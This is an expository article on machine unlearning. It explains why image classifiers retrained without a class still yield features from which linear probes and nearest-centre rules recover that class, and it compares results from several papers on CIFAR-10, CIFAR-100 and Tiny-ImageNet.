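# Why a network retrained without a class still encodes it: feature transfer and the retraining reference in machine unlearning

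## Class unlearning, retraining and linear probes

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the effect of chosen training data from a trained model. In class unlearning, the data to remove are all the examples of one or more classes. For a model that sorts pictures into ten kinds of object, this could mean every picture of a ship. The obvious way to do this is to train a new model from scratch on the remaining data. Most researchers treat a model retrained this way as the standard for judging methods that need less computation.

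A network retrained without a class can still encode it. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on the ten-class picture collection CIFAR-10, leaving out each class in turn. The retrained networks scored 0% on test pictures of the missing class, so by the most natural test they had no trace of it. The researchers then trained a simple linear classifier on the networks' internal features (the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer), with labels for all ten classes. This classifier recognised 77.35% of the missing class's test pictures on average, where blind guessing would give 10%. The networks started from random weights and never trained on the deleted pictures, so their features cannot contain information leaked from them.

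### Feature extractor and head

Both numbers can hold at once because an image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, written φ, is nearly the whole network: a long stack of layers that takes a picture x and turns it into a list of numbers φ(x), the feature vector. A CIFAR-10 picture goes in as 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, three colour values each) and comes out of ResNet-18's extractor as 512. The head is the last layer, and all it does is

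f(x) = Wφ(x) + b

Here W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b holds one extra number per class. To score class k, the head multiplies each feature by the matching weight in row k, sums the products and adds b_k. The head predicts the class with the highest score.

A feature vector is a point in a 512-dimensional space. The head can only divide this space with flat boundaries into one region per class. If pictures of two classes land in the same place, no choice of W and b will separate them. Training therefore works mainly by changing the extractor so that it places the classes far enough apart for flat boundaries to separate them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, similarly describe the job of a deep classifier as producing a final representation that a linear classifier can easily use.

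The 0% accuracy comes from the head. No picture carries the missing label during retraining, so the head either has no row for that class or has a row whose score training only lowers. The network therefore almost never predicts that class, wherever φ puts the picture. Deleting the class's row of W from the original network would also give 0%, without changing φ.

### What to forget, and why

The full training set D consists of a forget set D_f and a retain set D_r. D_f contains the examples to forget, here all the training examples of the forgotten class, and D_r contains the rest. When the forgotten class is one of the ten in CIFAR-10, D_f has 5,000 images and D_r has 45,000. The original model is trained on all of D. The retrained model starts from random weights and is trained only on D_r. An unlearned model is produced by an approximate method that edits the original model, typically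 with a little further training. Because the original model's weights were trained partly on D_f, people worry that information from D_f may remain in the unlearned model.

Privacy law was the first motive for machine unlearning. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, trace the word "unlearning" to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, and most of the early work to rules such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people ask for their personal data to be erased. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report by the board of Europe's data protection authorities, counts erasure among the data rights that people exercise most often. Guidance from CNIL, the French authority, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, extends such rights from training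 datasets to AI models that are not anonymous. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, begin with an email one of them had received from the UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn, and researchers could no longer use their data.

Later work added other reasons for unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues list removing copyrighted books, artists' styles, poisoned training examples, and knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon.

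Most of these requests do not correspond to a class. One person's records are usually a small part of several classes, and a copyrighted book is not a class. Face recognition is the clearest exception, because each person can be a class. Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, give the example of a face service that deletes a person on request. Otherwise, class unlearning is mostly a test bed. Gao and colleagues chose it because class labels make the result easy to score.

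Retraining would answer any of these requests, but Ginart and colleagues point out that a large training run can take weeks, and a service that retrains for one request may have to start again for the next. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduce the amount of retraining with a scheme called SISA, which splits the training data into separate shards, trains one model per shard and combines the models' answers, for instance by majority vote. After a deletion, only the models whose shards held the deleted examples need retraining. This made unlearning up to 4.63 times faster than full retraining on simple tasks, but only 1.36 times faster on ImageNet, a large photo collection.

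Sharding is nearly useless for forgetting a whole class, because thousands of examples split at random will end up in practically every shard. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on an unlearning competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, notes that when the forget set is scattered this way, even clever systems take as much computation as plain retraining. Researchers are therefore interested in approximate methods, which can need much less training. On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues used 200 passes through the data for the retrained model and 3 for nearly all the approximate methods they tested.

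### Exact unlearning and the "gold standard"

An unlearned model should be as good as a retrained one, but it is not obvious how to check this. Comparing their weights doesn't work, because training starts from random numbers and goes through the data in random order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Bourtoule and colleagues add that two models trained on different data can also end with the same weights.

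The formal definition therefore compares probabilities. Let A(D) stand for the model that training algorithm A produces from D, which is a random outcome, and let U be the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if

U(A(D), D_f, D) has the same distribution as A(D_r).

Under this definition, unlearning produces each possible model with the same probability as training on the retain set alone. Ginart and colleagues stated this for the deletion of single data points, and Bourtoule and colleagues gave much the same definition a few months later.

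A looser version, which borrows its form from the theory of differential privacy, allows a small mismatch. For every set R of possible models it requires

Pr[A(D_r) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), D_f, D) ∈ R] + δ

and the same inequality with the two probabilities swapped. Setting ε and δ to zero gives back exact unlearning. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no set of models may be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

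Retraining passes the exact test trivially, because A(D_r) has the same distribution as itself. According to *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, the only known exact methods for non-convex models, such as deep networks, retrain all or part of the model from scratch. Bourtoule and colleagues also argue that a model trained from scratch without a person's data serves as a certificate to that person that the data are gone. Gao and colleagues report that the field widely regards retraining on the retain set as the "gold standard", and Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training*, use the same phrase for exact unlearning. Researchers judge an approximate method by how close its models come to retrained ones.

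The definition of exact unlearning compares two ways of making a model and doesn't limit how much information about the forgotten class the resulting model can encode. A retrained network meets the definition whether or not its features separate ships perfectly from everything else. Whether this makes retraining the wrong standard for class unlearning is disputed. We have to examine a retrained network's features to find out whether they separate the forgotten class.

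### Linear probes and class centres

A linear probe is a replacement head that serves only for measurement. Alain and Bengio, who proposed the method, compared probes to thermometers and insisted that the measurement must never change the network. For a retrained model, the procedure that Gao and colleagues follow is this:

1. Set the network's own head aside and freeze φ, so that its weights no longer change.
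2. Run all the training pictures through φ, the forgotten class included, and keep each feature vector with its label.
3. Train a new linear classifier on these vectors, with one row of weights per class.
4. Run the test pictures through φ and the new classifier, and count the correct answers separately for forgotten and retained classes.

Probe accuracy is the share of correct answers in step 4. Output accuracy is the same share, measured with the network's own head instead of the probe.

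The forgotten class returns at step 2, where the probe trains on 5,000 labelled pictures of it, although φ trained on none. Probe accuracy therefore measures how well flat boundaries can separate the class in φ's feature space once labels are available. For ten classes and 512 features, the probe has 5,130 parameters, compared with about 11 million in the network. Fitting it is a convex problem, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language processing, Belinkov (2021) distinguishes the probe's performance from the original model's and warns that a successful probe does not show that the network itself uses the information.

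A nearest-centre classifier is simpler still and involves no fitting. For each class k, the forgotten one included, one averages the feature vectors of its training pictures to get the centre μ_k. A test picture then gets the class whose centre is closest, that is, the k for which ‖φ(x) − μ_k‖ is smallest. This is a linear classifier too, as a line of algebra shows:

‖φ(x) − μ_k‖² = ‖φ(x)‖² − 2μ_k·φ(x) + ‖μ_k‖²

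The first term is the same for every class and drops out of the comparison. What remains is a head whose rows are the centres μ_k and whose offsets are −½‖μ_k‖². The probe can choose any rows and offsets it likes, while the nearest-centre rule has to take these. It is the stricter test of whether a class forms a compact cluster of its own, and on Gao and colleagues' retrained CIFAR-10 networks it recognised 47.06% of the forgotten class's pictures, well below the probe. (The order can reverse on a single class, because the probe's fit is a compromise over all of them.)

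A made-up example with two features shows how output accuracy can differ from the other measures. Suppose a network trained on cats and trucks puts cats around the point (4, 0) and trucks around (0, 4), and its head uses the first feature as the score for "cat" and the second as the score for "truck". Frogs, which were not in the training data, fall around (2, 2). A frog at (2.2, 1.9) scores 2.2 as a cat and 1.9 as a truck, so the network outputs "cat". Its output accuracy on frogs is always zero because the head has no output for "frog". If we add a centre for frogs at (2, 2), the frog's squared distance is 6.85 to the cat centre, 9.25 to the truck centre and 0.05 to the frog centre, so the nearest-centre rule gives "frog". The feature vector is the same in both cases. If the frogs had the same features as the cats, neither a probe nor a new centre could separate them.

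The measures barely differ on the original model, whose head was trained on every class. Gao and colleagues got about 94% on CIFAR-10 whether they used the network's own head, a probe or class centres. The gap between 0% and 77% appears only when the head and the features differ in their exposure to the class.

### The test datasets

Most of the measurements use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, three datasets of small colour images. The CIFAR-10 counts come from Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, and the Tiny-ImageNet counts come from *Tiny ImageNet*, a page in the Olympus software documentation. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes.

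| Dataset | Classes | Training pictures per class | Test pictures per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 500 | 50 |

Tiny-ImageNet's organisers never released the labels of its official test set, so researchers test models on the 50 validation pictures per class instead.

The last column matters when reading accuracies on a single forgotten class, because one test picture changes the accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 2 points on Tiny-ImageNet. If the true accuracy is near 50%, sampling only 50 test pictures gives a standard error of about seven points. Gao and colleagues reduce this error by averaging over several forgotten classes. They use all ten classes on CIFAR-10 but only five on each of the other two datasets, so their CIFAR-10 figures are the most reliable.

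## How much of a never-seen class a probe recovers

The 77% figure for CIFAR-10 comes from one of six settings in which Gao and colleagues probed retrained networks. In that setting they left out one class. In the others they left out three CIFAR-10 classes, or either one class or a tenth of all classes from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The design was the same throughout, except that the Tiny-ImageNet networks were ResNet-50s, which are deeper than ResNet-18. The retrained networks' own heads again scored 0% on the forgotten classes in every setting. The table shows the percentage of the forgotten classes' test pictures that a probe and the nearest-centre rule each recognised.

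| Dataset | Classes forgotten | Original, probe | Original, nearest centre | Retrained, probe | Retrained, nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 | 94.02 | 93.99 | 77.35 | 47.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 of 10 | 94.00 | 93.92 | 67.33 | 37.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 of 100 | 75.00 | 75.00 | 85.20 | 70.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 of 100 | 75.90 | 75.68 | 60.94 | 43.18 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 of 200 | 60.80 | 60.00 | 46.40 | 71.20 |
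| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 of 200 | 66.08 | 65.00 | 30.36 | 44.30 |

Blind guessing would give 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. The lowest figure in the table, 30.36%, is about 60 times chance.

### Forgetting more classes

Recovery falls as the number of forgotten classes grows. It is 10 points lower for the larger set than for a single class on CIFAR-10, 24 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 16 points lower on Tiny-ImageNet. A probe on the original network recognises the classes in the larger sets about as well as the single classes, or better, so they are no harder in themselves.

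Removing more classes changes several things at once. The network trains on fewer kinds of object, so it may develop less varied features. The probe also has to tell the forgotten classes from one another, and every mix-up between two of them counts as an error. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 groups of five related ones, and Gao and colleagues always removed two whole groups. One of their sets consists of all five kinds of tree and all five kinds of flower. Removing every tree keeps the network from learning features from maples and willows that might have helped the probe recognize oaks.

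Cai and colleagues trained a detector that only has to tell forgotten-class features from retained-class features, so mix-ups among the forgotten classes don't affect its score. That score, the AUC, is the chance that the detector ranks a random forgotten-class picture above a random retained-class one, so guessing gives 50%. With 20 forgotten classes on CIFAR-100, the AUC was 96.4% for the original ResNet-18 and 89.8% for the retrained one. Retraining therefore also makes the forgotten classes harder to tell from the retained ones, and mix-ups among the forgotten classes can't fully explain the lower recovery.

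The one-class figures on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are rough because each class has few test pictures and because classes differ a lot. Across the five Tiny-ImageNet classes that Gao and colleagues forgot one at a time, probe accuracy had a standard deviation of 16.88 points, more than twice the seven points that sampling explains. The mean of 46.40% therefore has a standard error of about 7.5 points, and the fall to 30.36% is only about two standard errors. The one-class mean on CIFAR-10 is much steadier, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. The fall on Tiny-ImageNet alone could be luck, but probe accuracy also falls on the other two datasets, and the nearest-centre results show the same pattern.

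### The cost to the retained classes

In the table's row for CIFAR-100 with one forgotten class, the probe surprisingly recognises more of the class's pictures when applied to networks that never trained on the class (85.20%) than when applied to the original networks, which did (75.00%).

The results of Cai and colleagues suggest that this is not just chance. Their score is the harmonic mean of retained-class accuracy and 100 minus the recovery, so it drops when a probe recognises more of the forgotten class. With one forgotten class on CIFAR-100, the original networks scored 43.75 and the retrained ones 29.93. On Tiny-ImageNet, they scored 44.45 and 37.48. Retained-class accuracy varies too little to produce such gaps, so the probe must have recognised more of the forgotten class after retraining. However, each figure is an average over only three choices of class, and on CIFAR-100 the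 scores vary by 17 to 21 points from one choice to the next.

Part of the answer lies in what the accuracy on a single class measures. It counts how many of the class's own pictures a classifier catches, and ignores pictures of other classes that end up under the same label. A classifier that called every picture a bear would recognise 100% of bears. Recovery therefore has to be read next to the accuracy on the retained classes, which Gao and colleagues also give for the retrained networks:

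| Dataset | Classes forgotten | Own head | Probe | Nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 | 94.74 | 90.49 | 93.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 of 10 | 95.37 | 85.64 | 91.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 of 100 | 76.01 | 74.09 | 73.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 of 100 | 76.50 | 69.34 | 70.98 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 of 200 | 66.52 | 65.90 | 63.57 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 of 200 | 66.38 | 65.21 | 59.37 |

The probe is less accurate than the network's own head on the retained classes in every row. On CIFAR-100 with one forgotten class, the gap is 1.92 points, or about 190 of the 9,900 retained-class test pictures. That is nearly twice the number of test pictures in the forgotten class. In the original networks, the gap is about eight pictures. Gao and colleagues don't report which labels the 190 pictures received. If many of them received the forgotten class's label, the 85% is partly the result of the probe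 assigning that label too often.

A wide border around the forgotten class would not be surprising. A network usually fits its training pictures almost perfectly, so the retained classes cluster more tightly in the training features than they do on new pictures. The forgotten class doesn't tighten in this way, because the network never fitted any of its pictures. A probe that learns its borders from the training features may therefore leave the forgotten class too much room.

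With ten forgotten classes on CIFAR-100, the probe correctly classifies 609 of 1,000 forgotten-class pictures, but gets about 644 fewer retained-class pictures right than the network's own head. Over all 100 classes, it is slightly less accurate than that head, which cannot predict the ten forgotten classes at all. The recovery figure alone therefore makes the features look better than they are. The recovery is still real, because even if the probe assigned all 644 pictures to forgotten classes, they would be only 7% of the retained-class pictures, whereas 61% of the forgotten-class pictures receive the correct label out of 100.

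The same trade-off accounts for most of the gap between the probe and the nearest-centre rule. On CIFAR-10 with one forgotten class, the probe correctly classifies 303 more of the 1,000 forgotten-class pictures than the nearest-centre rule does, but 254 fewer of the 9,000 retained-class ones. Over all ten classes, the probe's accuracy is 89.2% and the nearest-centre rule's is 88.7%. The two classifiers differ mainly in where they put the border between the forgotten class and the retained ones.

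On Tiny-ImageNet, the nearest-centre rule is more accurate than the probe on the forgotten classes but less accurate on the retained ones. For a single forgotten class, its accuracy is 71.20%, compared with 46.40% for the probe. Over all classes, the probe is more accurate in all six settings.

Accuracy over all classes is also a fairer way to see what the network loses by never training on a class, because moving a border can't inflate it so easily. For a probe on CIFAR-10 it falls from 94.0% in the original networks to 89.2% when one class is missing from training and 80.1% when three are. On CIFAR-100 it falls from 74.5% to 68.5% with ten classes missing, and on Tiny-ImageNet from 65.1% to 61.7% with 20 missing. (With a single class missing out of 100 or 200, this measure says very little, because the class contributes so few of the test pictures.)

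### Lower figures from other papers

Two other papers recovered much less on CIFAR-10. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) also used a ResNet-18 with one forgotten class, and its probe recognised 45.14% of that class after retraining, compared with 98.20% in the original network. *ESC* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) used a smaller network, All-CNN, and got 44.40% after retraining, compared with 86.40% before. The papers differ in the network, its starting weights and how long they trained the probe, any of which could affect the result. All three figures are far above the 10% expected from random guessing, but they range from 44% to 77%, so the highest should not be used to represent the whole literature.

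Lee and colleagues also tested the larger datasets, with a tenth of the classes forgotten. On Tiny-ImageNet, the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes was 90.50% for the original network and 63.30% for the retrained one. On CIFAR-100, it was 69.40% for the original network. The paper prints 87.80% for the retrained one, which must be a misprint, since the combined score beside it works out only with 57.80%. On both datasets, the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, the source of Tiny-ImageNet's pictures. The Tiny-ImageNet classes were therefore not really new to the retrained network, and the 63.30% isn't directly comparable with the 30.36% that Gao and colleagues got from random starting weights.

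### Model accuracy and training length

Cai and colleagues looked for a pattern across 66 settings, each combining a dataset, a network and a number of forgotten classes. The datasets include food photographs, bird species, traffic signs and three-dimensional shapes. They used the linear probe that Lee and colleagues introduced as the "Knowledge Retention score".

The probe's training settings were chosen on one half of each test set and the results reported on the other half, so that a lucky choice of settings could not inflate the reported accuracy. This makes the accuracy on single classes even noisier, because half of a Tiny-ImageNet class is 25 test pictures, and each one changes the accuracy by four percentage points.

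A probe on the retrained network recovered more of the forgotten classes when a probe on the original network was more accurate on the remaining classes. This held for each size of forget set.

On its own, a correlation between accuracy and recovery could just reflect how easy each dataset is. Traffic signs, for example, have bold shapes and colours, so almost any set of features will separate them, whether or not the network trained on a given sign.

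This explanation does not fully account for a second result. Cai and colleagues also tracked networks during retraining and found that recovery rises over the training epochs (passes through the data), along with accuracy on the remaining classes. The dataset and the forgotten classes stay the same here, and only the amount of training changes. As a network gets better at the classes it trains on, its features for the missing class also improve, probably because features that separate many classes well are useful for others too.

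This tendency has exceptions. In Gao and colleagues' results, a probe recovers more of a single class on CIFAR-100 (85%) than on CIFAR-10 (77%), although the retrained networks are far less accurate on CIFAR-100. This may be partly because a CIFAR-100 network retrained without one class still learns from 99 others, compared with nine for CIFAR-10. The wide border described above may also account for some of the gap.

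Cai and colleagues also give an example that needs no probe. They retrained a network for three-dimensional shapes without pianos, then looked up the training shapes whose features were closest to those of a piano. The five nearest were all pianos. One query proves little, but it shows what the percentages mean in practice. The network gives pianos similar features, although it was never trained to group them.

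### Probing a network that never trained

One objection to all these results is that the probe trains on labelled pictures of the forgotten class, so the probe may do the learning while the network contributes little. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) similarly warn in *Source-Free Class Relearning* that classifiers trained with labels of the forgotten class may build a new region for it even where the features retain little structure.

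Cai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 by probing a ResNet-18 with random, untrained weights in the same way as the retrained network. The probe recognised 4.61% of the forgotten-class pictures, compared with 75.50% on the retrained network.

The random and retrained networks share nearly everything that could let a probe recover the forgotten classes without any learning in the network. They have the same architecture, and their probes use the same pictures and labels, with 512 features and 500 labelled training pictures of each forgotten class. If these were enough, the random network would do about as well as the retrained one. The 71-point difference must come from training on the other classes.

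The 4.61% is still above the 1% that blind guessing would give. Random filters preserve some information about a picture, probably colour and rough layout, and a probe can use a little of it. This small part of the recovery does not come from training the network.

Cai and colleagues repeated the comparison using a small neural network as the probe, which can draw curved boundaries. It also recovered the forgotten classes from retrained networks, and recovered far less from a random one. The probe's simplicity therefore doesn't explain the random network's poor result either.

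The random network thus provides a floor for probe results, which shows that most of the retrained network's 75.50% comes from features learned from other classes rather than from the probe alone. Dehghani and colleagues apply the same reasoning to unlearned models. When they test whether an unlearned model still holds traces of a class, they subtract the retrained model's result, because features learned without the class can also support recovery.

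The control shows that training on the remaining classes matters, but it doesn't show whether the images, the labels, or simply the large number of classes is responsible.

### Segmentation and detection

Classifying a whole picture is easier than segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, or detection, where it draws a box around each object and names it. Cai and colleagues retrained networks for both of these harder tasks and probed them. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes, they retrained without five classes. They also tested detection on COCO, a larger collection, again leaving out five classes.

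| Task | Measure | Original, probe | Retrained, probe | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, PASCAL VOC | IoU | 67.56 | 42.26 | 63% |
| Detection, PASCAL VOC | AP | 63.38 | 40.11 | 63% |
| Detection, COCO | AP | 34.08 | 19.72 | 58% |

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area they cover together. Average precision (AP) summarises how many objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are false alarms. A box counts as correct here if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

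Retraining reduces what a probe recovers more here than in most of the classification results. The probe of Gao and colleagues kept 82% of the original accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one forgotten class and 80% on CIFAR-100 with ten. Only Tiny-ImageNet with 20 forgotten classes was lower, at 46%.

Some of the difference comes from the measures. Suppose a dog covers 100 pixels, and the probe finds 80 of them but also marks 40 pixels of the sofa as dog. Its accuracy on the dog's pixels is 80%, but its IoU is 80/140, or 57%. IoU and AP penalize false positives, which accuracy on the forgotten class ignores. The number of forgotten classes also matters, since retraining without five of PASCAL VOC's 20 classes leaves out a quarter of what the network could learn from the dataset.

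The training itself may also differ. A photograph that stays in the training data because it shows a sofa can also show a dog. Cai and colleagues count the pixels and objects of a deleted class as background. If their retraining did the same, the network was still trained on dogs, and it was trained to treat them as background, like walls and grass. A classifier retrained without dogs gets no such training. This difference would lower recovery for a reason unrelated to how well features transfer.

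The probe still recovers a good deal. In one of the paper's examples, a new head trained on the retrained network's features finds the dog again in both tasks. However, the numbers in the table come from one set of five classes per dataset, and the reported spread covers only variation across repeated training of the probe.

### Averages that include frozen networks

Cai and colleagues also average their main classification results over 21 settings. A linear probe recognises 80.11% of the forgotten-class pictures from the original models' features and 78.44% from the retrained models' features. These averages are not enough to show that retraining makes almost no difference to the features.

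In 12 of the 21 settings, the feature extractor is a frozen backbone, a large pretrained network whose weights stay fixed. Examples are CLIP, trained on images and captions from the web, and ArcFace, trained on faces. "Retraining" in these settings refits only the head. The probe uses the same features as before, without the head, so its result can't change. When one person is forgotten from a face dataset, the probe's result is 98.89% both before and after retraining.

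The whole 1.67-point average drop must therefore come from the nine settings, out of 21, in which the network itself trained again. Averaged over those nine alone, the drop is about 3.9 points (1.67 × 21 / 9), which is still modest but more than double the published difference.

The frozen backbones also fail the experiment's basic condition, that the features come from a network that never trained on the class. CLIP's web pictures almost certainly include most of the everyday objects in CIFAR-100. The vision transformers (a newer type of image network) that Gao and colleagues tested alongside their ResNets have the same problem. They started from ImageNet weights, and only the final ten epochs of training left out the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10, a probe recognised 97.71% of that class, compared with 98.17% in the original model. ImageNet contains many dogs, ships and trucks, so this near-perfect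 recovery is little evidence of how well a probe recovers a class the network has never seen.

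## What a probe result shows and what shifts it

It is tempting to say that a retrained network still contains information about the forgotten class. In the strict sense of information theory this is true, but it has little to do with training. A picture of a ship already shows that its subject is a ship, and the extractor computes the feature vector from the picture alone. If X is a random picture and Y is its class, then

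I(φ(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

This is the data-processing inequality, where I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. It means that no training can make the features carry more information about Y than the pixels do. With ten equally common classes, the uncertainty about Y is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and knowing the pixels removes nearly all of it.

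An untrained network may preserve most of those 3.3 bits too, because its features differ for almost any two pictures. In the extreme case, encrypting every picture with the same secret key preserves all the information, since the owner of the key can restore every pixel. Yet a linear classifier trained on the encrypted pictures would do no better than guessing. A useful definition of "encodes the class" therefore has to specify how the class is to be read out.

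### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) supply such a definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. One first chooses a family V of permitted classifiers. Each classifier assigns a probability p to the correct label, and its surprise is −log₂ p. H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest average surprise that any member of V can reach when it sees the features Z, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without seeing them. The usable information is the difference:

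I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, it is close to what a linear probe measures. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, so the label carries about 3.3 bits. If the best linear classifier always gives the correct label a probability of one half, its surprise is 1 bit, and about 2.3 bits are usable.

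Processing can increase usable information, although it can never increase mutual information. For example, a linear classifier does poorly on raw pixels but well on a trained network's features. When a retrained network "still encodes" ships, its extractor maps pictures to features that let a linear classifier pick out the ships. The information about any particular ship comes from its picture, not from the network's weights.

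The probe learns the class's name and its location in feature space from the 5,000 labelled pictures of ships in its own training data. A high score means that the class is easy to learn from the network's features. It doesn't mean that the network stored anything about ships, and a network that never trained on ships had no information about them to store.

Researchers describe such results differently. Gao and colleagues write that the forgotten class remains linearly separable after retraining, largely because learned features transfer. Yong and colleagues take their own 45% as a sign that the class is no longer linearly separable after retraining. The disagreement depends partly on the comparison used, since 45% is far below the original network's 98% but far above the 10% expected from guessing.

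### What the probe learns by itself

A probe can also succeed without much help from the features. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict grammatical categories from a language model's features. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because the labels are random, the probe has to memorise the label for each word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores highly on both, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the features.

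This control doesn't carry over directly to pictures. In text, the same words appear in the training and test data, so memorised labels help on the test, whereas every test picture is new. A linear probe also couldn't memorise much of CIFAR-10. With 512 features, a flat boundary can typically separate only about 1,000 points with random two-way labels, but the training set has 50,000 pictures.

The probe may still learn a genuine rule for recognising ships from crude features any network would supply, such as patches of blue. Probing the untrained network described above tests for this. Giving the probe fewer labelled pictures of the forgotten class also limits what it can learn.

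### Five labelled pictures or five thousand

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, averaged the features of five forgotten-class pictures and counted how many other pictures of the class fell closest to that average. They did this for ten forgotten classes per dataset, with three training runs for each. On CIFAR-10, the retrained ResNet-18s reached 41.5%, not far below the 47.06% that Gao and colleagues got from centres averaged over 5,000 pictures.

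Some loss is inevitable with so few examples. Let s² be the average squared distance between a picture of the class and the true class centre. If the centre is instead an average over k pictures, the expected squared distance from a new picture is

s²(1 + 1/k)

With five pictures the expected squared distance is 20% larger than it should be, and with 5,000 it is 0.02% larger. The accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls only slightly despite this handicap, which suggests that a few labels are enough to locate the class roughly. (The two papers trained their networks separately, so a gap of under six points shouldn't be given much weight.)

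The result is less impressive when compared with the untrained network, which scored 25.5% on the same five-picture test. Training on the other nine classes added only 16 points. On CIFAR-100, the retrained networks scored 25.5% and the untrained one 22.4%, so training added only 3.1 points.

This seems to contradict Cai and colleagues, who found that a full linear probe on CIFAR-100 scored only 4.61% with an untrained ResNet-18, against 75.50% with the retrained one. The five-picture test may be biased towards the forgotten class. In an untrained network, pictures within a class vary so much that the class centres lie close together. A new centre averaged from only five pictures can land far from all the others by chance. Any picture on that side of the other centres is then assigned to it, whatever the picture shows. A score of 22% could therefore mean that about a fifth of all pictures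 were assigned to the new centre. We can't rule this out from the recovery figure without the matching figure for the retained classes.

Habbati and colleagues warn that the test works poorly on CIFAR-100. Results varied by about 13 points from class to class, and they estimate that they would need about 40 forgotten classes, rather than ten, to settle their comparisons on that dataset. Plotting probe accuracy against the number of labelled images, for both retrained and untrained networks, would show much better how much the labels and the features each contribute.

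### Why CIFAR-10 results range from 44% to 77%

Even with the full set of labels, CIFAR-10 results for one forgotten class differ between papers. Lee and colleagues report 44.40%, Yong and colleagues report 45.14%, and Gao and colleagues report 77.35%.

The choice of class can't explain this. Yong and colleagues unlearned the airplane class, but the 77.35% is an average over all ten classes, with a standard deviation of 4.55 points. None of ten numbers can lie more than three standard deviations from their mean, so no class in that experiment, including airplanes, scored below about 63.7%.

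Whether the researchers scored training or test pictures also matters little for a retrained network, which was trained on neither. Yong and colleagues define their forget set as part of the training data, so their percentages appear to describe training pictures, while the other two papers give test results. A probe on Lee and colleagues' retrained All-CNN recognised 41.28% of the class's training pictures and 44.40% of its test pictures. The difference was larger for their original network, at 98.40% and 86.40%.

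Lee and colleagues used an All-CNN that was much less accurate than a ResNet-18, which could have lowered their result. The other two papers both used ResNet-18, so architecture cannot explain the gap between their results.

Those two ResNet-18s were trained differently. Yong and colleagues trained for at most 50 epochs, compared with 200 for Gao and colleagues. Cai and colleagues found that recovery rises during retraining, so shorter training could account for some of the gap, though nobody has measured how much. The starting weights, however, should have raised recovery. Yong and colleagues began with a network trained for 30 epochs on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes but no airplane class, so their "retrained from scratch" model had learned from far more than nine classes.

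The accuracy on the retained classes points to a different cause. The table gives percentages for a probe in each paper and for the nearest-centre rule of Gao and colleagues. The figures over all ten classes weight each class equally.

| Source and classifier | Original, all classes | Retrained, forgotten class | Retrained, retained classes | Retrained, all classes | Loss over all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
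| Gao and colleagues, probe | 94.0 | 77.35 | 90.49 | 89.2 | 4.8 |
| Gao and colleagues, nearest centre | 94.0 | 47.06 | 93.31 | 88.7 | 5.3 |
| Yong and colleagues, probe | 98.1 | 45.14 | 98.26 | 92.9 | 5.2 |
| Lee and colleagues, probe | 86.0 | 44.40 | 84.38 | 80.4 | 5.6 |

The papers differ by 33 points on the forgotten class but by less than one point in the last column. Losing the class entirely, with no change elsewhere, would mean a drop of 8 to 10 points, and the drop in all three papers is between about half and two-thirds of that. The two rows for Gao and colleagues use the same networks, but the forgotten class scores 77% with one classifier and 47% with the other. Much of the disagreement therefore probably comes from where each probe draws the boundary around the forgotten class, rather than from how well the features separate it. The agreement in the last column is only suggestive,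 because the figures from Yong and colleagues come from training pictures, on which retained classes look unusually well separated.

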